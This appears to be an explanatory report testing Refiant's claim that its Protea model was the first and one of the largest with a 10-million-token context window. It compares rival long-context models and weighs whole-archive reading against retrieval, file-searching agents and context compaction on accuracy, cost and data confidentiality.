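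A model that has worked at some context length in a demonstration, under the developer's own conditions, can perform much worse as a product for customers. When Subquadratic introduced its first model in May 2026, *Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026), by the company's chief executive, reported a research result of 83% on MRCR, a test with several near-identical requests in one long conversation. The production model scored 65.9%.

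These are the main candidates for "first" and "largest", with the access each developer offered at the time:

| Model | Announced | Longest stated input | Access | Published evidence on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Early 2024 | 10 million tokens, in research | 128,000 tokens as standard, 1 million in private preview | Google's research tests |
| LTM-2-mini (Magic) | August 2024 | 100 million | None offered | Recall of linked random codes |
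| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 10 million | Free download | Needle test, prediction of program code |
| Regent (Alchymia Labs) | April 2026 | No limit | Download advertised | None |
| SubQ (Subquadratic) | May 2026 | 12 million, in research | Private beta of a 1-million-token model | Recall of one planted fact |
| Protea (Refiant) | July 2026 | 10 million | Free hosted service | None |
| Pokee-Isaac 28B (Pokee AI) | August 2026 | 10 million | Paid hosted service | RULER at 10 million tokens |

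### Longer windows in research

Google reported testing Gemini 1.5 Pro in research at up to 10 million tokens in 2024, more than two years before Protea. But the standard version for customers took only 128,000 tokens, and Google offered the million-token version to a limited group of developers and companies, noting that the full window was computationally intensive.

That August, Magic announced a context window ten times longer. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) introduces LTM-2-mini, the company's first model with a 100-million-token window, and a test called HashHop. The tester fills the input with shuffled pairs of random codes, where the second code of one pair is the first code of another. The model is given a starting code and has to write out the chain that follows from it. No pair stands out from the rest the way the planted sentence does in an ordinary needle test.

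A model of Magic's design, trained on such codes, had perfect recall at every tested length up to 32 million tokens, even on chains of six steps. At 100 million tokens, its recall was between 85% and 95%. This is good evidence that a model can store and look up information at Protea's context length.

But Magic had trained that model specifically for this task. It also trained a prototype on code changes, but said the prototype was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models and not yet good enough at writing code. Magic called the announcement a research update and offered no public access. LTM-2-mini therefore doesn't contradict a claim about products, but it does mean Refiant's internal 100-million-token prototype was not the first model with a context of that length.

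### Llama 4 Scout

Scout is a much bigger problem for Refiant. Meta announced it in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) on 5 April 2025, with a window of 10 million tokens, and offered the weights for download the same day. The model has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Refiant said competitors had so far only promised a product like Protea, which is hard to reconcile with people having been able to download Scout for over a year.

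Refiant's best defence is that downloading Scout did not give anyone a working 10-million-token service. Meta says Scout fits on a single H100 chip if the weights take 4 bits each. At that precision they occupy about 55 GB of the chip's 80 GB, which leaves about 25 GB for the KV cache. Even if Scout needed as little cache per token as GPT-OSS-120B, 25 GB would hold fewer than 700,000 tokens. Using the full window would have required several more chips and software to spread the cache across them.

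A company that hosted Scout for others therefore had good reason to serve a much shorter window than Meta advertised. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, lists "up to 10M tokens" among its capabilities, but this repeats the advertised window and doesn't show how much text Microsoft's own service accepted.

There is also doubt about how well Scout works at 10 million tokens. Meta trained it with a context length of 256,000 tokens, so the full window is about 39 times as long. To extend the window, Meta left the position encoding out of some layers and adjusted the attention scores for longer inputs. As evidence that this worked, Meta reported a needle test and a measure of how well Scout predicted 10 million tokens of code. The second result is weak evidence that Scout can use distant text, since nearby lines are often enough for prediction.

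Refiant cannot rule out Scout for this weakness without also ruling out Protea, because nobody has shown that either works well at 10 million tokens. The hardware argument is better, because most people who want to ask questions about an archive cannot set up half a dozen data centre chips, and for them a website that accepts the whole archive is new. But that would make Protea the first hosted service with a context of that length, which is less than Refiant claimed.

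### Subquadratic's 12 million tokens

Refiant's remark about promises fits Subquadratic much better. On 5 May 2026, two months before Protea's launch, Dangel described a research result at 12 million tokens. The product in the same announcement, SubQ 1M-Preview, was available only in private beta.

More evidence came in June from *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues. It describes a model trained mostly on texts of 1 million tokens, with some of 2 million. At 12 million tokens, the model still found a single planted fact 98% of the time, though the report calls its tests at such lengths exploratory.

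Appen's *Technical Benchmark Brief* reports the same 98% at both 6 million and 12 million tokens, with one failure in 50 samples at each length. The brief attributes these results to a "nano" variant, whereas Ramirez and colleagues report theirs for SubQ-1.1-Small. Finding a single planted fact is an easy test, but Appen's results have the advantage of coming from an outside company.

In June, Subquadratic was giving SubQ 1.1 Small to selected partners and planned to release other models with context windows of 2 million to 12 million tokens later in the year. In November, its website still listed SubQ 1.1 Small as in early access.

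The company launched Savant, its 4-million-token model, on 2 December. Subquadratic's *Efficiency is Intelligence* openly offers keys to Savant's API, which lets other software use the model. Filling the context window costs 40 cents, at $0.10 per million input tokens, and Subquadratic says the answer begins after 45 seconds. Savant's window is a third of the length in the May announcement and less than half of Protea's, so Refiant's claim was right about this competitor in July and would still be right in December.

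### Models with no stated limit

TechCabal's *Alchymia Labs releases Regent, a production language model with no context limit* reproduces an announcement from April 2026. Alchymia Labs, which builds AI for developing economies, calls Regent the first production language model from Africa. Regent came out three months before Protea, and its context window is longer if "no limit" is counted as a length.

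The phrase describes how much text Regent can take in, not how much it can remember. Regent is mostly a state-space model with a fixed-size memory, which Alchymia's *The model built for decisions that matter* puts at about 1 GB. After a billion tokens, this would leave about one byte per token, far less than the text takes up, so Regent would have to lose most of the detail. It also has some attention layers for precise recall, but they use a sliding window that covers only recent text.

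Any model with a purely fixed-size memory can keep processing text indefinitely in this sense, so counting all such models as having infinite windows would make "largest" meaningless.

Alchymia advertises free downloads of Regent models with 7 billion to 50 billion parameters, but gives no test results for long inputs. Its web page compares Regent with other models, including a Llama 4 with 70 billion parameters. Meta announced no Llama 4 model of that size, which is a reason to be careful with the page's other figures.

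Alchymia was not the first to make such a claim either. In a press release in The National Law Review (2025), the start-up iFrame AI announced a deal worth nearly $20 million with a cloud provider to launch a model with an "infinite context window". Refiant's claim is at least more useful than these, because someone can test a figure of 10 million.

### Which claims hold

| Possible meaning of the claim | Does it hold for Protea? |
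|---|---|
| One of the longest advertised windows open to the public | Yes. Scout's was equally long, and only models with no stated limit went further |
| The longest input in any published demonstration | No. Magic had reported 100 million tokens and Subquadratic 12 million |
| The first public model with a 10-million-token window | No. Scout came 15 months earlier |
| The first hosted service to accept 10 million tokens from anyone | Probably, if the service really accepts them and no host had offered Scout's full window |
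| The first to work reliably for customers at that length | Unknown. Refiant has named no customers and published no results |

The claim about size is fair, mainly because Refiant wrote "one of the largest". The claim to be first is misleading. People could already get a model with such a long context window, but most readers would take "the first product of its kind to ship to production at this scale" to mean that none was available.

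Naicker told reporters at the launch that long-context AI "hasn't really been commercially available". This version of the claim is easier to defend, since a free download is not a commercial service. But Protea was free too, so it may not have been a commercial product either.

Any lead Refiant had was short. In August 2026, *Pokee-Isaac 28B* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described a model with the same 10-million-token window. Pokee AI offers the model to individual developers at $0.15 per million input tokens, or $1.50 for a full window (*10M tokens with real recall*).

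Pokee-Isaac also came with test results, including a score of 93.3% on RULER at 10 million tokens, averaged over 12 of the 13 tasks with ten samples each. Zhu and colleagues left out the other task because it cannot run at such lengths. They also report that one Nvidia B200 chip reads text at up to 137,200 tokens a second, which works out to about 73 seconds for the full window.

These are the company's own measurements, and some differ between the report and Pokee AI's website. The website gives 94.0% on RULER, close to the report's figure, but only 0.368 on MRCR at 1 million tokens, compared with 0.500 in the report. The website's scores for using software tools are mostly higher, so it probably describes a later version that got better at those tasks and worse at recall.

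Some of Pokee-Isaac's weights come from Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B, which makes it a little more plausible that Protea also adapts another company's model.

### The windows of the leading models

Refiant's premise was that the most capable models struggle beyond a few hundred thousand tokens. If this referred to how much text the models accept, it was already out of date, because the leading developers had settled on context windows of about 1 million tokens.

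In late 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still had limits of about 1 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic gives the same window for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. A chart by Subquadratic puts Google's Gemini model Hydrogen at 1 million tokens. Subquadratic is a competitor, but its figure matches Gemini's limit when Protea launched.

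Protea's largest version accepts about ten times as much text as these models. Its smallest version, which accepts up to 1 million tokens, has no real advantage in length over any of them.

Some coverage of the launch put Claude's limit at 500,000 tokens, which was wrong for developers who used Claude through its API. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a 1-million-token window for both models, and Willison noted the change on 13 March 2026, almost four months before Protea's launch. An Anthropic support page lists the same limit for those two models and Opus 4.7, and "200K+" for all others, so 500,000 doesn't match either group. The figure may have come from one of Anthropic's chat subscriptions, which can have different limits from the API.

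Pricing gives the premise a little more support. In March, according to Willison, OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.4 once an input passed 272,000 tokens, and Google did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000. Anthropic had just stopped charging extra for long inputs, so a request of 900,000 tokens cost the same per token as one of 9,000.

The premise is most convincing as a claim about accuracy, but some leading models were much weaker than others. In the MRCR results that Dangel published two months before Protea's launch, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 74%.

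## Reading a whole archive at once, compared with searching it

Most of the uses Refiant named for Protea do not require a model to read the whole archive at once. Software can search for the relevant passages, or a model can read the documents one at a time. Reading everything at once is most promising for questions that depend on links between documents that nobody knew to look for. No known study has compared these approaches at 10 million tokens, but several 2026 studies show where each tends to fail.

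### Which questions need everything in view

Suppose an insurer has 4,000 claims files of 2,500 tokens each, just enough to fill Protea's largest context window. If the insurer wants to find the clause on flood damage, the answer is in one place, so the rest of the archive doesn't help. Counting the claims that lack a police report requires looking at every file, but a model can check each one separately. Finding claims that contradict each other requires comparing them, and 4,000 claims make about 8 million pairs.

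Even the question about contradictions rarely requires reading the whole archive at once. A model can record the date, place, people and vehicles in each claim, and software can then group the claims that seem to describe the same accident. This fails if the model didn't record the important detail. For example, two strangers in different towns might both claim for the same cracked blue vase. A model that really used the whole archive could detect that match.

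Refiant's other uses divide up in much the same way:

| Use | Search should be enough | Needs every document, one at a time | May need many documents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase | Where does the program calculate sales tax? | Which functions have no description? | Do any two parts make incompatible assumptions? |
| Regulatory archive | What is the deadline for reporting a leak? | How many rules set a deadline under 30 days? | Which rules conflict? |
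| Clinical trials | What dose did patient 212 receive? | What was the average dose among patients with headaches? | Do the odd results have an unrecorded cause in common? |
| Long-running agent | Which file did it change on Monday? | How many of its tests failed? | Is it repeating an old mistake in a new form? |

### How the alternatives work

With retrieval, the model receives only the passages that best match the question. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave the model the top five passages, each 1,200 tokens long. Consecutive passages overlapped by 100 tokens, which helps keep sentences at the boundaries whole.

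BM25, a long-established ranking formula, looks for the question's words in each passage. With common settings, a passage's score is

score = Σ ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)) × 2.2f ÷ (f + 0.3 + 0.9L)

where the sum runs over the words in the question. N is the number of passages, n is how many of them contain the word, f is how often the word occurs in this passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. In an archive of 10,000 passages, a word that occurs in only ten of them counts about ten times as much as a word that occurs in half. Repetition adds little, as ten mentions in a passage of average length count only about twice as much as one.

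Dense retrieval compares vectors instead of words. A small model turns each passage into a vector that represents its meaning, and the software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. This lets "car crash" match "vehicle collision", but it can also return passages on the right subject with the wrong facts.

Another approach is to summarise in stages. A model reads one part of the archive and writes notes of limited length. It then reads the next part together with the notes, updates them, and repeats this to the end, where it answers from the notes alone. The model may drop an early detail before reaching a much later part that makes it relevant.

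An agent with file tools chooses what to read. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) stored the documents as text files and let models search them with standard commands such as grep, which finds every line containing a given word or pattern. One of their test questions asks for a translation of a sentence from Kalamang, the language Google used to demonstrate Gemini's long context. The agent searched the roughly 19,000 lines of a Kalamang grammar for a word from the sentence, read 36 lines around a match, and then read more of the surrounding text, but not the whole grammar.

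If the agent's context gets too long, the agent summarizes its findings and remaining plan, then continues in a new conversation that starts with the summary. This is called compaction.

### Questions with evidence everywhere

Earlier research comparing long context with retrieval is inconclusive. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) summarises it as favouring long context when resources permit and retrieval for its lower cost, with contradictory results in recent work. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions tested, because results depend heavily on whether the evidence is in a few passages or spread across the archive.

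Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, tested the second kind. They collected financial reports, university data and property documents, and asked questions such as which universities have a graduation rate above 90% and fewer than 5,000 undergraduates. There were 329 questions at each archive size, and the archives in the largest group averaged 7.8 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

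| Archive size | Read whole | Notes in stages | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 80.2 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
| 1 million | 50.7 | 45.0 | 17.4 |
| 4 million | Too long for the model | 22.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 million | Too long for the model | 11.1 | 1.2 |

This is the best evidence for Refiant's position. Reading everything worked best wherever it was possible, and retrieval was nearly useless on large archives. But the retrieval system was unlikely to do well, because in most of the tests at 4 million and 10 million tokens it fetched fewer passages than there were documents. The score for reading everything also fell by 30 points between 128,000 and 1 million tokens, so a model of this quality with a 10-million-token window might not have done well either.

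Lu and colleagues produced the correct answers with a method that may be the best one for these questions, but they did not test it. They had three models extract the same figures from each document, kept the values that a majority agreed on, and put them in a table. Software then answered each question with a database query. When people checked 1,000 of the extracted records from each of two collections, they agreed with 94% in one and 99% in the other, and a second review found that the models had been right in every disputed case. An insurer or a drug company could build such a table once and query it thousands of times. However, it would have to choose the columns in advance, so the table could not answer questions about details nobody had thought to include, such as blue vases.

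### Questions with evidence in a few places

Belcak and colleagues compared models reading all the text at once with agents that never held more than 16,000 tokens at a time. On AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions about real documents totalling around 100,000 tokens each, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65% when it read everything and 84% as an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% and 83%, a difference of one question. On LOONG, which has 1,600 questions about financial reports, legal cases and academic papers, working as an agent raised Opus's average score from 70.1 to 79.3 and Sol's from 79.3 to 82.7.

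The gap was much wider on RULER with inputs of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens. Sol recalled 65.5% of the required items when it read the whole text and 96.4% as an agent. These inputs fit in its window, so a lack of room does not explain the low score. Part of the agent's advantage probably came from its tools, since some RULER tasks involve finding the most frequent words, which a short program can count. Opus showed a similar gap, but its window holds only 200,000 tokens, so its score for reading the whole text is a poor baseline.

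The agents also scored about the same as the "full-input" baseline on LongBench v2, whose documents run to about 2 million words. This result is less informative than it looks. With Opus, the baseline took in only about 35,000 new tokens per question and reused far more from earlier steps, which suggests that it was also an agent opening files selectively.

Belcak and colleagues conclude that long contexts are unnecessary for the tasks they tested, but accept that other tasks may benefit from them. The inputs in AA-LCR and LOONG are also a small fraction of the length Refiant advertises. An agent searching a larger archive has more files to look through and more misleading matches to reject.

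Wang and colleagues measured this effect. They used a fictional company's files, including emails, chats, tickets and meeting transcripts, and asked the same 500 questions as the collection grew from 1.7 million to 601 million tokens. All the methods used the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. At the smallest size, a file-searching agent scored 77.4 and BM25 scored 74.7. At 8.5 million tokens, close to Protea's largest window, both scored about 70. At 601 million, BM25 scored 50.5 and the agent scored 30.7.

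The agent did poorly partly because its text search returned at most 30 file names, unranked, and its reading tool showed only the first 8,000 characters of a file. When the team gave it BM25 as its search tool, the agent scored 69.4 on a sample of 150 questions with the full archive, compared with 54.8 for BM25 alone and 36.9 for the original agent. It also used 101,000 tokens per question, down from 895,000.

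The agent's persistence helped most when a question asked for every item of some kind. With 50 million tokens of files, the original agent scored 56 on such questions and BM25 scored 27, presumably because BM25's five passages rarely cover a long list. An insurer looking for every claim that mentions a certain repair shop should therefore not rely on a single search.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared grep with dense retrieval on 116 questions about past conversations. Grep was generally more accurate, but the scores depended heavily on which agent software ran the model. Wang and colleagues also found that scores varied with the software. On their smallest archive, three agent programs with the same model and files scored 86.3, 82.3 and 43.9.

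Word searches also need clean text. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that errors from converting a PDF to text made keyword matching noticeably worse. Old insurance claims are often scans, so this could be a serious problem. A search for the correct spelling misses a garbled word. A model that reads the whole archive would receive the same faulty text, but it can often work out the word from the ones around it.

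### Agents that work for a long time

Refiant also suggested that a long window would let agents keep track of their earlier reasoning. An agent's history grows with every command and result, and compaction inevitably discards some of it. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that records coin tosses. If it keeps only a short summary, it will eventually be unable to report the result of a particular toss.

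Compaction caused little loss of accuracy. Across six sets of long tasks, it changed Opus's score by between −3.7 and +5.6 points and Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4. When the team made the agent start a new conversation after every action, Opus scored 70.2% instead of 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and Sol scored 82.4% instead of 84.4%. *CliffCompaction* (2026), which uses fixed rules to shorten old tool outputs, also reports that coding agents with a limited context can match or beat those that keep everything.

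Weaker models may not do as well. Qwen 3 Coder Next's score on the same software test fell from 53.0% to 3.6% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, mostly because its long-winded steps left little room for progress between compactions.

An agent can recover lost details by searching a file that contains its complete history. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) combines summaries with a word-for-word log. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a similar system in which the agent can search a history of more than 10 million tokens while reading only 100,000 to 1 million of them. This gives the agent access to as much history as Protea's largest window would hold, although it can miss a detail if nothing prompts it to search.

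### The price of 100 questions

Suppose a company has 100 questions about an archive of 10 million tokens. *Inference Pricing*, the cloud provider DigitalOcean's price list from 18 November 2026, gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Storing text in a cache for an hour costs $16 per million tokens, and each use of the stored text costs $0.20 per million. No leading model accepts 10 million tokens, so the prices for long readings are hypothetical. The waiting times assume the speed Pokee AI reports for its 10-million-token model, about 73 seconds for a full window.

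| Method | Input cost of 100 questions | Time spent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole archive for each question | $8,000 | 73 seconds per question, 2 hours in all |
| Read it once and keep the KV cache | $358 | 73 seconds for the first question, almost none for the rest |
| Agent with ranked search, 100,000 tokens per question | $80 | Under a second per question, plus several searches |
| Retrieve 20,000 tokens per question | $16 | 0.15 seconds per question, plus one search |

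Caching the archive costs $160, and each of the other 99 questions costs $2. If the questions come in over several days and the cache expires, each new session costs another $160. Answers of 500 tokens each would add $2 to the total in every row, and preparing the archive for dense retrieval would add less than $1.

Caching makes a long reading far cheaper, but each question after the first still costs more than 12 times as much as it would with retrieval. A company with all its questions ready could put them in a single request and pay $80 for one reading, though a model may give worse answers to 100 questions at once.

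The choice of model matters as much as the method. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $16 per million tokens for long inputs, twice its price for short ones, so 100 full readings would cost $16,000, compared with $150 at Pokee AI's price. Waiting times vary even more. A model designed like GPT-OSS-120B would need at least four hours on one H100 chip for each reading, or nearly 17 days for all 100.

Protea was free at launch, so its users would not have paid for this. Refiant would still have had to cover the computing cost, which is a reason to expect usage limits or fees later.

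### Arguments for and against a single reading

The main advantage of reading everything is that no search can leave out the crucial passage. Search misses a lot. Even in Wang and colleagues' smallest archive, the five passages that BM25 chose included all the relevant evidence for only 56% of the answerable questions. With the full archive, the best of the three methods they compared, the agent with ranked search, found 72% of the relevant documents.

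However, a model can also miss text it has received, as Sol's 65.5% score on RULER shows. A model with sparse attention selects which parts of the text to use, and users cannot see what it left out. An agent's searches are recorded, so someone can spot a missing search term and search again.

Reading a whole archive at once can also reveal links between documents that a search would miss. An agent that reads a batch number in one report can search for it in the others, but it has no reason to do so if neither document looks unusual by itself. This is the strongest argument for a context window like Protea's, but it assumes that the model notices such links, and Llama-4-Maverick's scores on contradictions in BEAM show that a model may not.

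A single reading may well be worth $80 when the question is about a fraud ring or a dangerous side effect. The delay may not matter if the work can run overnight, and the alternatives can be slower. In a small test by Lu and colleagues with an open model, taking notes in stages on the largest archives took an average of 13 hours per question. But at 1 million tokens, taking notes was faster, at 70 minutes compared with 121 minutes for reading the text whole.

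Checking the answer is a more serious problem. With retrieval, a reviewer can read the 20,000 tokens (about 30 pages) that the model received. When the model reads the whole archive at once, the evidence could be anywhere in 15,000 pages. The user can ask the model for exact quotations and file names, and software can confirm that the quotations exist. This catches invented quotations but not an exception that the model missed on another page.

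For many questions, reading each document separately is a good compromise. Checking 4,000 claims one by one for a police report uses the same 10 million tokens as a single reading, so it costs about the same $80. With full attention, it needs only one four-thousandth as many comparisons between tokens. It also produces a separate answer for each claim, so a reviewer can check a random sample and estimate how often the model is wrong.

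### Confidentiality and location

Claims files and trial records are also confidential, so it matters where the model runs. In April, Refiant presented its compression work partly as a way to avoid sending such data to outside servers. According to SiliconANGLE, the company argued that relying on large technology companies' cloud servers creates a privacy risk, and said it was talking to companies that wanted to run models on their own hardware.

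African coverage emphasised this. TechCabal suggested that Nigerian banks, which must install automated anti-money-laundering systems, could run them locally without moving sensitive data across borders. It noted that Africa's roughly 250 data centres have only 0.6% of the world's capacity. Ajayi, in *South African AI startup Refiant raises $5 million to cut AI energy*, said telecoms and government services could also benefit.

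Protea instead requires users to send their archive to Refiant's platform. Refiant has no known published terms for what happens to uploaded data, and it has not said in which country it processes the data. On the information available, a bank that liked the April proposal for its privacy would have little reason to upload its customer records to Protea.

Searching an archive is easier to do locally than reading all of it, because the model needs only a short context, which takes much less memory. Belcak and colleagues ran five open models on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. Qwen 3.6 27B solved 65.0% of the software repair tasks with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 68.6% without one. They did not test these local models on document archives, but the same arrangement would let a company search its files without sending any data outside the company.

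A company that prefers a stronger cloud model can still keep the archive and the search index on its own machines. Each question would then send 20,000 tokens to the cloud, or 0.2% of a 10-million-token archive. But those passages may be the most sensitive ones, and 100 questions could expose up to a fifth of the archive.

Refiant may eventually be able to let customers process long inputs on their own machines. The system VoLo Earth Ventures tested reportedly needed little enough memory to fit on an ordinary laptop. If memory use stays that low with long inputs, a version of Protea that customers could install themselves would suit the banks and government departments in the April coverage much better than the hosted service.
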